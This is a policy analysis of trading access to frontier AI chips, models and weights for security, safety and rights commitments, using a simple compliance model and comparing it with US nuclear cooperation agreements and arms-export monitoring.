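# Conditioning access to frontier AI on safety and rights commitments

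## What is exchanged, and when a recipient has reason to comply

Conditional access to frontier AI means supplying the most capable general-purpose AI models, or the chips that run them, only to recipients that accept conditions on their behaviour. On 19 November 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to buy advanced American chips, as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, and the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was to monitor compliance. The statement did not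 list the requirements. A policy brief, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), raised the question of publishing them.

States have long attached similar conditions to nuclear technology, weapons and loans. They can do the same with AI because only a few parties control what goes into it. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), Nvidia largely controls the design of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML largely controls the supply of the lithography machines that manufacturers need to make them.

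### The parties and their promises

In an access-for-commitments bargain, a supplier that controls a technology gives a recipient access to it in return for promises about how the recipient will behave. Either party may be a state or a company, and often a state and a company are on the same side. For example, Nvidia earns the money from selling chips to G42, but the US government decides whether those chips can be exported.

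Recipients make three kinds of promise. Security conditions require them to protect the technology from theft or diversion, which is the transfer of an exported item to a user or purpose that the export licence does not allow. Safety conditions require them to prevent dangerous AI development or use, for instance by regulating who may train very capable models. Rights conditions forbid them to use the technology to violate people's rights, for instance by tracking dissidents. A bargain may secure one of these promises without the others. In its statement on G42 and Humain, the Commerce Department mentioned security and reporting but not dangerous uses or surveillance.

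How much a recipient gives up by making a promise depends heavily on the kind of promise. A company that has paid for 35,000 chips already wants to protect them from theft, so a security condition mostly requires more of what it would do anyway, unless it could earn more by reselling the chips than by using them. A government that relies on surveillance to stay in power gives up something it values when it accepts a rights condition. The difficulty with safety conditions is partly a collective action problem. Dennis and colleagues observe that all states may gain from common safety standards while each has an incentive to ignore them, especially a state that fears for its own AI industry. Making access to AI depend on participation could change that incentive, and several proposals to trade access for commitments are based on this idea.

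### What a supplier can take back

The supplier's hold on a recipient depends on what it has supplied. It keeps the most control with hosted access, where people use a model over the internet while it runs on the supplier's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes several levels of hosted access. Users may work through an app, send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), or use an API that also lets them fine-tune the model (train it further for their own needs). At every level, the supplier keeps the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can end access immediately. It can also inspect requests, filter answers, log activity and flag abnormal use, although attackers trying to defeat these safeguards still succeed at a high rate. If the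 supplier ends access, the recipient keeps only what it has already made with the model.

A customer can instead rent computing power and run its own programs on chips in someone else's data centre. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that the Chinese company Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* favours renting over exporting chips because renting allows more control. The provider sees how much computing a customer uses, which hints at the size and possible risk of the project, and it can restrict or halt that use in real time. However, cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor what their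 customers run, partly for privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical means.

Enforcement also depends on who can cut off access. If an Indonesian company owns the data centre, US officials cannot shut it off themselves. They can set conditions on the chips that the company buys, but for years they did not restrict rentals. That changed on 19 November 2026, when a US rule took effect that BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round chip controls. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Much of the capacity in South-East Asia is under contract to Chinese customers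 for five to seven years, so an operator that stops early gives up years of income.

Chips keep working after delivery even if the supplier later objects to how the buyer behaves. Nvidia wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The draft US Chip Security Act avoids suggesting that kill switches be mandatory and would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The supplier can still withhold the next shipment. This matters because chips age, and a recipient that stops receiving new ones falls further behind the leading developers each year.

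However, the ageing of chips helps less with safety than with leverage. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, pointed out that as algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to build a model with a given dangerous capability. A stock of chips too old to build the best model may therefore have become good enough to build a harmful one.

Weights are the extreme case, because whoever holds a copy can run the model without its developer. Once a developer releases a model as open-weight, publishing its weights for anyone to download, no one can recall it. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but copies saved or posted elsewhere remain. A developer that finds a hazard in a closed model can patch or withdraw it. It cannot reliably do either with open weights, or monitor their use centrally, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model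 Risk Management* (2026). People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A supplier might give weights to one recipient under contract without publishing them, but it would have to rely on that recipient's honesty and security. Developers can mark each copy with a distinctive pattern in the weights to help trace a leak. Making these marks survive later changes to the model is still an open problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

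### Conditions before delivery and promises about afterwards

A supplier can require a recipient to meet some conditions before it delivers any chips, such as passing a law, building a guarded data centre or admitting inspectors. The supplier doesn't need to make threats, because the recipient gets nothing until it complies. A promise not to resell the chips or run surveillance systems on them is harder to secure, because the recipient already has the chips by the time it can break the promise. Some conditions met before delivery also depend on the recipient's later conduct, since a legislature can repeal a law it passed to win a licence.

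Delivering in instalments restores some of the supplier's leverage, because each batch can depend on the recipient's conduct since the last one. This suits chips, since a growing AI industry keeps needing more of them. Hosted access is the extreme case, because the supplier in effect delivers the service again with every request. Instalments hardly work for model weights, because the recipient needs only one delivery.

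### When keeping the promise pays

A small model shows when a recipient gains by keeping a promise about its later conduct. It has five quantities:

- V, the value to the recipient of the access on offer;
- A, the value of its best alternative, meaning the most useful technology it could get without accepting the conditions;
- C, the cost of complying;
- p, the chance that the supplier detects a breach;
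- q, the chance that the supplier, having detected a breach, cuts access.

The supplier's leverage is V − A, which is how much worse off the recipient would be if the supplier withdrew access and it had to use its best alternative. A supplier with the best technology may have very little leverage if the second best is nearly as good and comes without conditions.

A recipient that means to comply signs if access, less the cost of complying, beats the alternative:

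V − C > A

Once it has signed, it can keep its word and get V − C. Or it can break its word and save C, at the risk of falling back to A with probability p × q. The two lines of the derivation are:

Value of breaching = (1 − pq) × V + pq × A = V − pq × (V − A)

Complying is at least as good if V − C ≥ V − pq × (V − A), that is, if **C ≤ p × q × (V − A)**

The right-hand side is the expected penalty for a breach.

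A recipient can have reason to sign but not to comply, as in this example with invented numbers. Let V = 100, A = 60, C = 10, p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. The recipient signs because V − C is 90, which is more than A. But the expected penalty for a breach is 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8, which is less than C, so the recipient then breaches. If the supplier improves its monitoring and p rises to 0.8, the expected penalty becomes 12.8 and the recipient complies. If a rival then releases something better and A rises to 80, the recipient still has reason to sign, since 90 is more than 80. But the expected penalty falls to 6.4, so the recipient breaches again, although the supplier monitors and punishes as before.

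A signature therefore carries little information about whether a recipient will comply. A recipient that plans to cheat from the start expects V − pq × (V − A), which is more than A whenever V is more than A and punishment is less than certain, so it signs as readily as an honest one. In the first case above, it expects 92 from signing and cheating, against 90 for signing and complying. By the second condition, p × q must be at least C ÷ (V − A) to deter cheating. This threshold is 0.25 when A is 60 and 0.5 when A is 80, so if the rival improves by that much, the combined probability of detection and punishment must double. At A = 90, only a recipient that intends to cheat still gains by signing.

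The form of access affects A, the value of the recipient's fallback. When a recipient decides whether to breach, its fallback includes whatever the supplier cannot take back, so A may be higher after delivery than at signing. In the well-monitored case, where p is 0.8, if the chips already delivered raise A from 60 to 75, the penalty falls from 12.8 to 8 and the recipient breaches. For a recipient that holds a copy of the weights and wants nothing further from the supplier, A equals V and the penalty is zero, however good the monitoring.

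### Checking, enforcing and keeping a lead

We can ask of any such bargain whether the supplier could check compliance, whether the commitments held over time, and whether the supplier's leverage survived the arrival of other suppliers. These questions correspond to p, q and A respectively. The second corresponds least closely, because whether commitments last depends on all five quantities. But q is the one that depends on the supplier's own will, and a supplier that ignores breaches leads the recipient to expect the same next time.

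In December 2024, according to CNAS, neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. Two years later Nvidia announced that non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This should raise p for a promise not to move chips. The tool does much less for safety and rights promises, because an auditor who knows where a chip is still does not know whether it is training a dangerous model or matching the faces of protesters. Remote customers are also harder to identify and locate than hardware. Tan describes how they could split a training run across several data centres, hide their owners behind shell companies and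 mask their location with virtual private networks.

Enforcement can hurt the supplier, and recipients know it. Tan gives reasons for the United States to hold back from cutting off China's access to rented American computing power. Washington could use a cut-off to curtail Chinese AI quickly, but "only once", and doing so early would push Beijing to make its own chips sooner. It would also invite retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls in 2025 to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies already subject to them, China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, and the two governments then suspended both measures for a year. China had not made commitments in exchange for access, but the same reasoning applies to a recipient that has. If it can hurt the supplier in return, it has reason to put q low.

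Rival suppliers and free open-weight models are the obvious sources of A, but a supplier's own policies can also raise it. Chinese companies that can rent frontier-level chips abroad have less need to buy them, so Tan expects that closing the rental route would make conditional chip sales a stronger bargaining tool. The conditions can raise A too, because vetting customers costs data centres money and some may turn to Chinese chips to avoid it, giving Chinese suppliers a larger market to grow in. Suppliers can try to hold A down by contract. Dennis and colleagues mention terms that bar a recipient from developing competing models or tie it to the supplier's cloud. Such terms make later compliance more likely, but a country that wants its own AI industry will count them as a large part of C and may refuse to sign.

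### What the model leaves out

The model treats the recipient as one actor that weighs gains and losses at face value and decides once. In practice, the ministry that signs may not control the police force that would break the promise, and an election can replace the people who thought the bargain was worth making. Some breaches involve no decision by the recipient, as when a thief copies weights from a company that was trying to guard them.

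The calculation also leaves out reputation. A recipient caught cheating one supplier may find others wary, which adds to the penalty, and a government may keep a promise because it wants other governments to trust it. Persuasion can lower C. Officials who begin safety testing because a licence requires it may come to think it useful, and then keeping the promise is little burden and the threat hardly matters. Either reputation or persuasion could lead a recipient to comply where the calculation predicts a breach.

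A more serious omission is the possibility that the supplier withdraws access from a recipient that has complied. Let s be the chance of this, and suppose it is the same for honest and dishonest recipients. The expected penalty for a breach then shrinks to p × q × (1 − s) × (V − A), because the recipient may lose access even if it doesn't cheat. In the example with good monitoring, the penalty of 12.8 drops below the compliance cost of 10 once s passes about 0.22. At that level of risk, the recipient would still sign, since it can expect about 81 from signing and 60 from refusing, but it would stop complying.

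Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to doubt the promises of leading AI states, because few rich countries have met the United Nations target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. If a promise of access were broken, a country that had planned around it could end up more vulnerable and more dependent on outside help than before the offer.

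## Nuclear cooperation agreements

States have traded access to nuclear technology for promises about its use since the 1950s. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and agriculture. The United States had relied on secrecy, and a 1946 law had stopped it from sharing nuclear know-how even with Britain, its wartime partner. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did in 1952, and Eisenhower said that other countries would eventually have the knowledge too. By offering help while it was still ahead, the United States could at least ask for something in return.

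In 1954, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that allowed exports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that recipients used it peacefully. The early agreements covered particular items. A country that received a reactor promised to use that reactor peacefully, but it could build a second one on its own and use it for any purpose.

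The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, extended the promise to a country's whole nuclear programme. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members agree to help one another use it. The five members that had tested weapons before 1967 also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

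The treaty does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to about 5 per cent for most power reactors, or about 90 per cent for weapons. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. A member can build either kind of plant under inspection, and can leave the treaty at three months' notice. Suppliers that want more protection have to negotiate it themselves.

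### What a partner promises the United States

Any country that wants American reactors or reactor fuel must first conclude an agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress, set out the nine criteria that such an agreement must meet. A partner without nuclear weapons guarantees that:

- safeguards, meaning IAEA accounting and inspection, will cover what it receives in perpetuity;
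- safeguards will also cover all its other nuclear material;
- it will use nothing it receives for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose;
- the United States may demand the return of its exports, and of any bomb-usable material made with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement;
- it will pass nothing on without US consent;
- it will guard the material physically;
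- it will get US approval before enriching or reprocessing the material;
- it will get US approval for storing plutonium and highly enriched uranium;
- the same terms will apply to anything it builds with sensitive technology from the United States.

The conditions in these agreements cover security and safety, and none concerns how a government treats its own people. Congress nevertheless suspended nuclear cooperation with China over human rights after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989.

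The agreement does not itself authorise exports. Each one needs its own licence or other authorisation, so the United States can reconsider each time. The law also requires it to stop exports if the president finds that a partner without nuclear weapons has exploded a device or materially violated its safeguards, or that any partner has materially violated the cooperation agreement. But the president can waive this requirement by determining that stopping exports would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger US security. Because of the waiver, q, the chance of punishment after detection in the model above, depends on a political choice, even though the law appears to set it close to 1.

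The right to approve reprocessing can also weaken in practice. For a decade from 1978, the United States reviewed each Japanese request to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. In 1988 it gave advance consent for thirty years. This made approval predictable for Japan, but the United States no longer had a regular chance to refuse.

Congress reviews each agreement for 90 days of continuous session, with 30 days for consultation with its foreign affairs committees and 60 for a decision. If the agreement meets all nine criteria, it can take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both chambers. If the president has exempted the partner from any criterion, the agreement takes effect only if Congress approves it.

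Congress can also add conditions. It approved an agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the exports peacefully. President Bill Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement could begin operating that March, thirteen years after it was signed.

### How inspectors check

The IAEA checks compliance mainly through bookkeeping. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and each plant keeps accounts. At regular intervals the operator measures the stock, and inspectors test the result by counting items, weighing containers, reading radiation detectors and sending samples to a laboratory. They then compare the stock with the books:

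Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Between visits, inspectors leave seals on containers and cameras over storage ponds. If a seal is broken, they know which container to measure again, although the break does not prove that anyone has stolen anything.

Nuclear material accounting works because a bomb needs kilograms of a few materials that are hard to make. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a state to make one bomb. These materials give off characteristic radiation, and a state needs large, specialised plants to produce them. Exporters also report their shipments, so the agency can check governments' records against each other. Power reactor fuel is the easiest to track because it comes in numbered assemblies that weigh hundreds of kilograms and are lethally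 radioactive after use. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so AI proposals modelled on nuclear cooperation agreements cannot rely on the same kind of accounting.

Even nuclear material is much harder to count when it is a liquid, a powder or a gas. Suppose that a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, and a discrepancy of that size could be measurement error alone. Inspectors partly compensate with cameras, process monitoring and frequent checks. A state with separated plutonium may need only weeks to make a weapon from it, so the IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth within a month, compared with three months for plutonium still in used fuel. Suppliers try to keep their customers from enriching and reprocessing partly because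 p, the chance of timely detection, is lowest for these activities.

The accounts also cover only what a government has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was an NPT member under inspection, and inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter controls, the protocol lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, take environmental samples over a wide area, and ask for access to undeclared sites. Kerr and Nikitin report that it was in force in 146 countries by September 2026. Among the 25 partners with active Section 123 agreements, only Argentina and Brazil did not have an Additional Protocol.

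### India's broken promise and its consequences

Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water. India promised both governments that it would use them peacefully, but it accepted no international inspections. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from CIRUS.

India called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its word. The argument was more plausible in 1974 than it seems now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had been studying nuclear explosions for digging canals and extracting gas. The agreements had not defined "peaceful", so later ones ruled out any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose.

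The explosion could be detected without inspectors, so the consequences for India depended on how its suppliers responded. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The United States kept shipping fuel to Tarapur, a power station near Mumbai with two American-built reactors. In a 1963 agreement, it had promised to supply Tarapur with enriched uranium for thirty years.

Congress tightened the terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to states without recognised nuclear weapons status. The condition applied to existing partners after a two-year grace period. India refused because it would have had to open the plants that mattered for a weapons programme to inspectors. It also complained, reasonably, that the United States was withdrawing access from a recipient that had complied. Tarapur was under IAEA safeguards,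 and India had not broken the terms on which it received the fuel.

In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two more shipments of fuel for Tarapur. President Jimmy Carter overrode the refusal. Congress could stop the fuel only if both chambers objected, and although the House did, the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let it through. The administration was cautious partly because of the used fuel already at Tarapur. If the United States broke the contract, India might consider itself free to end safeguards there and extract the plutonium. The fuel that the United States had already delivered therefore gave India leverage. Two years later the governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and China and Russia each did so in later years, so the United States lost its leverage over Tarapur.

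Most suppliers refused to sell India reactors or uranium for decades, and in the mid-2000s a uranium shortage forced its power stations to run well below capacity. But India did not give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1998 it tested more. By then the US government was starting to see India as a partner against a rising China. A 2006 law exempted cooperation with India from some of the Atomic Energy Act's requirements, and Congress approved the cooperation agreement itself in October 2008. India put its civilian reactors under safeguards and kept its military ones outside them. It also signed an Additional Protocol, which critics consider weak.

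The United States punished the breach late, then forgave it after 34 years because it wanted something else from India. Governments weighing a similar breach could conclude that a state important enough to the supplier can wait out the penalty. Supporters of the 2008 deal expected it to lead to sales of American reactors, but the Arms Control Association notes that no US company has sold one to India since. One obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

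South Korea shows that the same kind of threat can succeed. In 1975 it arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France while secretly working on a bomb. The United States warned that it would hold up financing for South Korea's next power reactor and reconsider the wider relationship, and in January 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase. South Korea depended on American troops as well as American reactors, so its best alternative to complying was much worse than India's. France had also not yet delivered the plant.

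### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms than the Atomic Energy Act requires. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, whoever supplied the material. US officials called the agreement the "gold standard", and President Barack Obama hoped it could be a model for the region. The UAE later gave a different kind of assurance for AI chips.

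The UAE gave up little by making the promise, because it had no enrichment programme and could buy fuel abroad. It also needed the agreement because its four reactors, though bought from South Korea, used American technology in their design. The UAE has since brought all four into operation and has kept its promise. This is encouraging evidence that such promises can last, but C, the cost of complying, was unusually low in this case.

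Saudi Arabia would not accept the same terms. Negotiations lasted more than a decade, mainly because it refused both the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026. The main differences are:

| | UAE, in force since December 2009 | Saudi Arabia, signed July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | None on UAE territory | Up to 5 per cent if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study; up to 20 per cent after a second study |
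| Inspection | Additional Protocol in force before the United States licenses exports | No Additional Protocol; extra IAEA inspections only at sites of US-Saudi cooperation |
| US right to demand return of exports | Also applies if the UAE enriches or reprocesses | Applies in the cases that Section 123 requires, such as a nuclear explosion |

The administration presents the special inspection arrangement as an adequate substitute for the Additional Protocol. It is fairly strict at sites of US-Saudi cooperation, where inspectors can arrive with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and take samples. But the Arms Control Association, which reviewed the text, concludes that inspectors would probably have no right to visit an undeclared site elsewhere in the country. The arrangement should make it easier to catch Saudi Arabia diverting American material, but would do much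 less to reveal a secret plant of the kind Iraq built. This gap matters because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb.

The 20 per cent limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade is done by that level. American officials may try to keep the technology secret by building and running the plant themselves, as a "black box" that Saudi staff cannot enter, but Saudi Arabia could still seize it if relations broke down. If the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich alone or with another foreign partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). Two side letters that may settle such details remain classified,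 as FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) also notes. FDD is a hawkish Washington think tank, so the objections do not come only from arms control groups.

The case for the agreement is that the realistic alternative might be worse. Saudi Arabia can legally enrich uranium under the NPT, with ordinary inspections and no American involvement. The agreement would give Washington thirty years of influence over the programme and a say in whether and how any joint enrichment proceeds. Whether this influence justifies the weaker terms depends largely on whether Saudi Arabia could soon obtain enrichment technology elsewhere.

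The day after the signing was complete, President Donald Trump posted that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement does not mention the Accords. The administration sent the text to Congress unchanged on 24 August, and White House officials continue to describe recognition of Israel as a condition, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Saudi Arabia therefore cannot be sure that keeping its written promises will be enough to receive the cooperation it signed for.

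As of early December 2026, the US-Saudi nuclear agreement is not in force. Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, expect a vote within days on a resolution to block it. *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the resolution is unlikely to pass. AGSI expects the agreement to take effect later in December. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress could still obstruct exports under the agreement.

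A minute attached to the UAE's 2009 agreement with the United States provides that the UAE's terms should be no less favourable than those given to any other state in the Middle East without nuclear weapons. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE can ask to renegotiate. A supplier that makes such a promise to its first customer finds it harder to relax the terms for the second, because the first can ask for the same treatment.

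### Does civilian help spread weapons?

A nuclear cooperation agreement might do harm even if everyone keeps its terms, because a country that learns to run reactors also learns things that are useful for building bombs. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this statistically using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, even when the help looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

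Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, which tempts leaders who feel threatened. In a Council on Foreign Relations article about a later book, Fuhrmann added that the effect is strongest when a country goes through an international crisis after receiving aid. India fits this account well. It fought China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965, while CIRUS was already producing plutonium.

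Four critics, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), replied to Fuhrmann's study in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and Fuhrmann answered them in the same exchange. Kroenig gave a rival account in *Importing the Bomb*, which used data on sensitive nuclear transfers, meaning help with the materials and plants that a bomb programme needs most directly, and found that these transfers were an important cause of proliferation. If the danger lies mainly in such transfers, a supplier can sell power reactors fairly safely and should concentrate on withholding enrichment and reprocessing. If Fuhrmann is right, though, even the gold standard leaves a good deal of risk.

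Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, went further and argued that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is overstated. Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons than countries without them. Energy programmes add technical capacity, but they also attract foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons programme easier to discover. They also make sanctions more painful, because a country that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose. The first mechanism corresponds to p in the model, and the second, which South Korea in 1976 illustrates well, corresponds to V − A.

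Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Fuhrmann counts many kinds of cooperation agreements, including those for research and training, whereas Miller counts energy programmes. A research reactor like CIRUS gives a government plutonium and experience without making its electricity supply depend on other countries. Both findings could therefore be true if small, cheap forms of help tempt governments to seek weapons more than they restrain them, while large power programmes create enough dependence to offset that temptation.

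Neither result establishes cause and effect. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help first, which would produce Fuhrmann's correlation even if the help had no effect. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can shift any estimate. The absolute risk is low on either account, since the great majority of the 2,000 agreements did not lead to a weapon. None of these studies settles whether safeguards work, because none could observe the same countries receiving the same help without conditions.

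### Rival suppliers and the common floor

The United States could set terms almost alone in the 1950s, but it soon lost that position. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States would not supply. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that such competition largely explains how fast nuclear weapons spread. Buyers can play competing suppliers off against one another and obtain sensitive technology with fewer conditions, while a supplier cartel reduces the number of countries that can get what they need for a bomb. Gheorghe expects cartels to be easiest to build when one great power dominates and hardest when several powers are intense rivals.

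In the book *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe describes a nuclear market that was competitive until 1974, regulated until 1990 and tightly controlled from 1991 to 2014. China, India and Israel got what they needed in the first period, while Brazil and Iraq came too late. This pattern fits Gheorghe's theory, though Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, describes the theory as an explanation at the level of the international system. Such a theory can help predict when suppliers will find it hard to cooperate, but it is less useful for explaining why a supplier relaxes its terms for one customer and not for another.

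India's test pushed the suppliers to cooperate. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in London in 1975, published common guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members, including Russia and China. In 1978 the United States alone began requiring customers without recognised nuclear weapons status to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. It lost business to less demanding suppliers for fourteen years, until most of the others adopted the same requirement through the group in 1992. In 2011 the group agreed that members should supply enrichment or reprocessing technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol or, until they have one, a regional safeguards arrangement.

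The guidelines are not binding, and the group has made exceptions when a large member wanted them. In September 2008 it exempted India from the 1992 condition under heavy American pressure. China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which does not meet the condition either, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group allows this.

Meanwhile the United States lost much of its export market. The US Government Accountability Office calculated that the US share of world exports of reactors and reactor parts fell from 11 per cent in 1994 to 7 per cent in 2008, and that the US share of nuclear fuel exports fell from 29 to 10 per cent. In mid-2024 Russia's state company Rosatom was building about 20 reactors abroad, the great majority of all reactors being built by foreign suppliers, and no US company was building any abroad. Saudi Arabia sought bids for its first two power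 reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but no American ones.

The timing gives some support to the view that competition forced the United States to drop the gold standard. In December 2013 the Obama administration announced that it would not require every partner to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, and its 2014 agreement with Vietnam contained only a non-binding statement that Vietnam intended to buy its fuel on the international market. But countries that compete to sell reactors do not necessarily compete to supply enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, so a customer that makes its own fuel is worth less to it. On enrichment, the commercial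 interests of US rivals have therefore helped to prevent Saudi Arabia from getting a good alternative to a US agreement.

Suppliers agreed on a minimum set of conditions, and much of it has lasted. Any country buying a reactor must still normally accept comprehensive safeguards, except India and, when China is the supplier, Pakistan. A ban on enrichment was never part of that minimum, and few customers accepted one. Politics also affects which terms suppliers insist on. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers used nuclear cooperation to strengthen strategic relationships, and found very little support for the idea that non-proliferation norms determined whom they helped. A government that sells reactors to strengthen a relationship will be reluctant to strain it by demanding strict inspections, even if no competitor is offering easier terms.

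If the Saudi agreement leads to a transfer of enrichment technology without the Additional Protocol, the United States will have departed from the minimum standard that it pushed the rest of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to adopt in 2011. Russia and China could then cite the American precedent to offer another customer the same terms. In its public assessment of the agreement, the administration does not discuss how such a transfer would affect the group.

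## Monitoring how exported weapons are used

The United States exports more weapons than any other country. In the 2024 fiscal year, its government transferred a record $117.9 billion of military equipment and services to foreign partners, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Recipients promise to use what they receive only for agreed purposes, to pass it to no one else without permission, and to keep it secure. Since 1996, the law has required the executive branch to monitor recipients and, as far as practicable, provide "reasonable assurance" that they comply.

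Weapons are in one respect a closer parallel to AI chips than reactors are, because a government can break its promise about a weapon by using it on the wrong people, without moving or losing it. Nuclear inspectors don't have to look for that kind of breach.

The United States does most of its monitoring through two programmes. When a foreign buyer deals directly with an American company, the company needs an export licence from the State Department, which monitors these commercial sales through Blue Lantern. When a buyer purchases through the US government, the Defense Department monitors the sale through Golden Sentry, which also covers most donated equipment.

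### Blue Lantern

A Blue Lantern check usually starts with a licence application. State Department officials compare the companies and people named in it with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. They also consider 20 warning signs, such as an unfamiliar end user or a request for a sensitive item that could harm US security if diverted, according to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022).

Officials who want a check normally ask the US embassy in the country concerned to make it. Embassy staff may do so before the State Department grants the licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. They confirm that the buyer exists, that it placed the order and that the stated purpose is plausible. After delivery, they can also ask to see the goods and the buyer's storage site.

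In the 2025 fiscal year, the State Department began checks on more than 390 licences and applications in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 per cent of them unfavourable, compared with more than one-third in 2024. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that a party to the deal existed.

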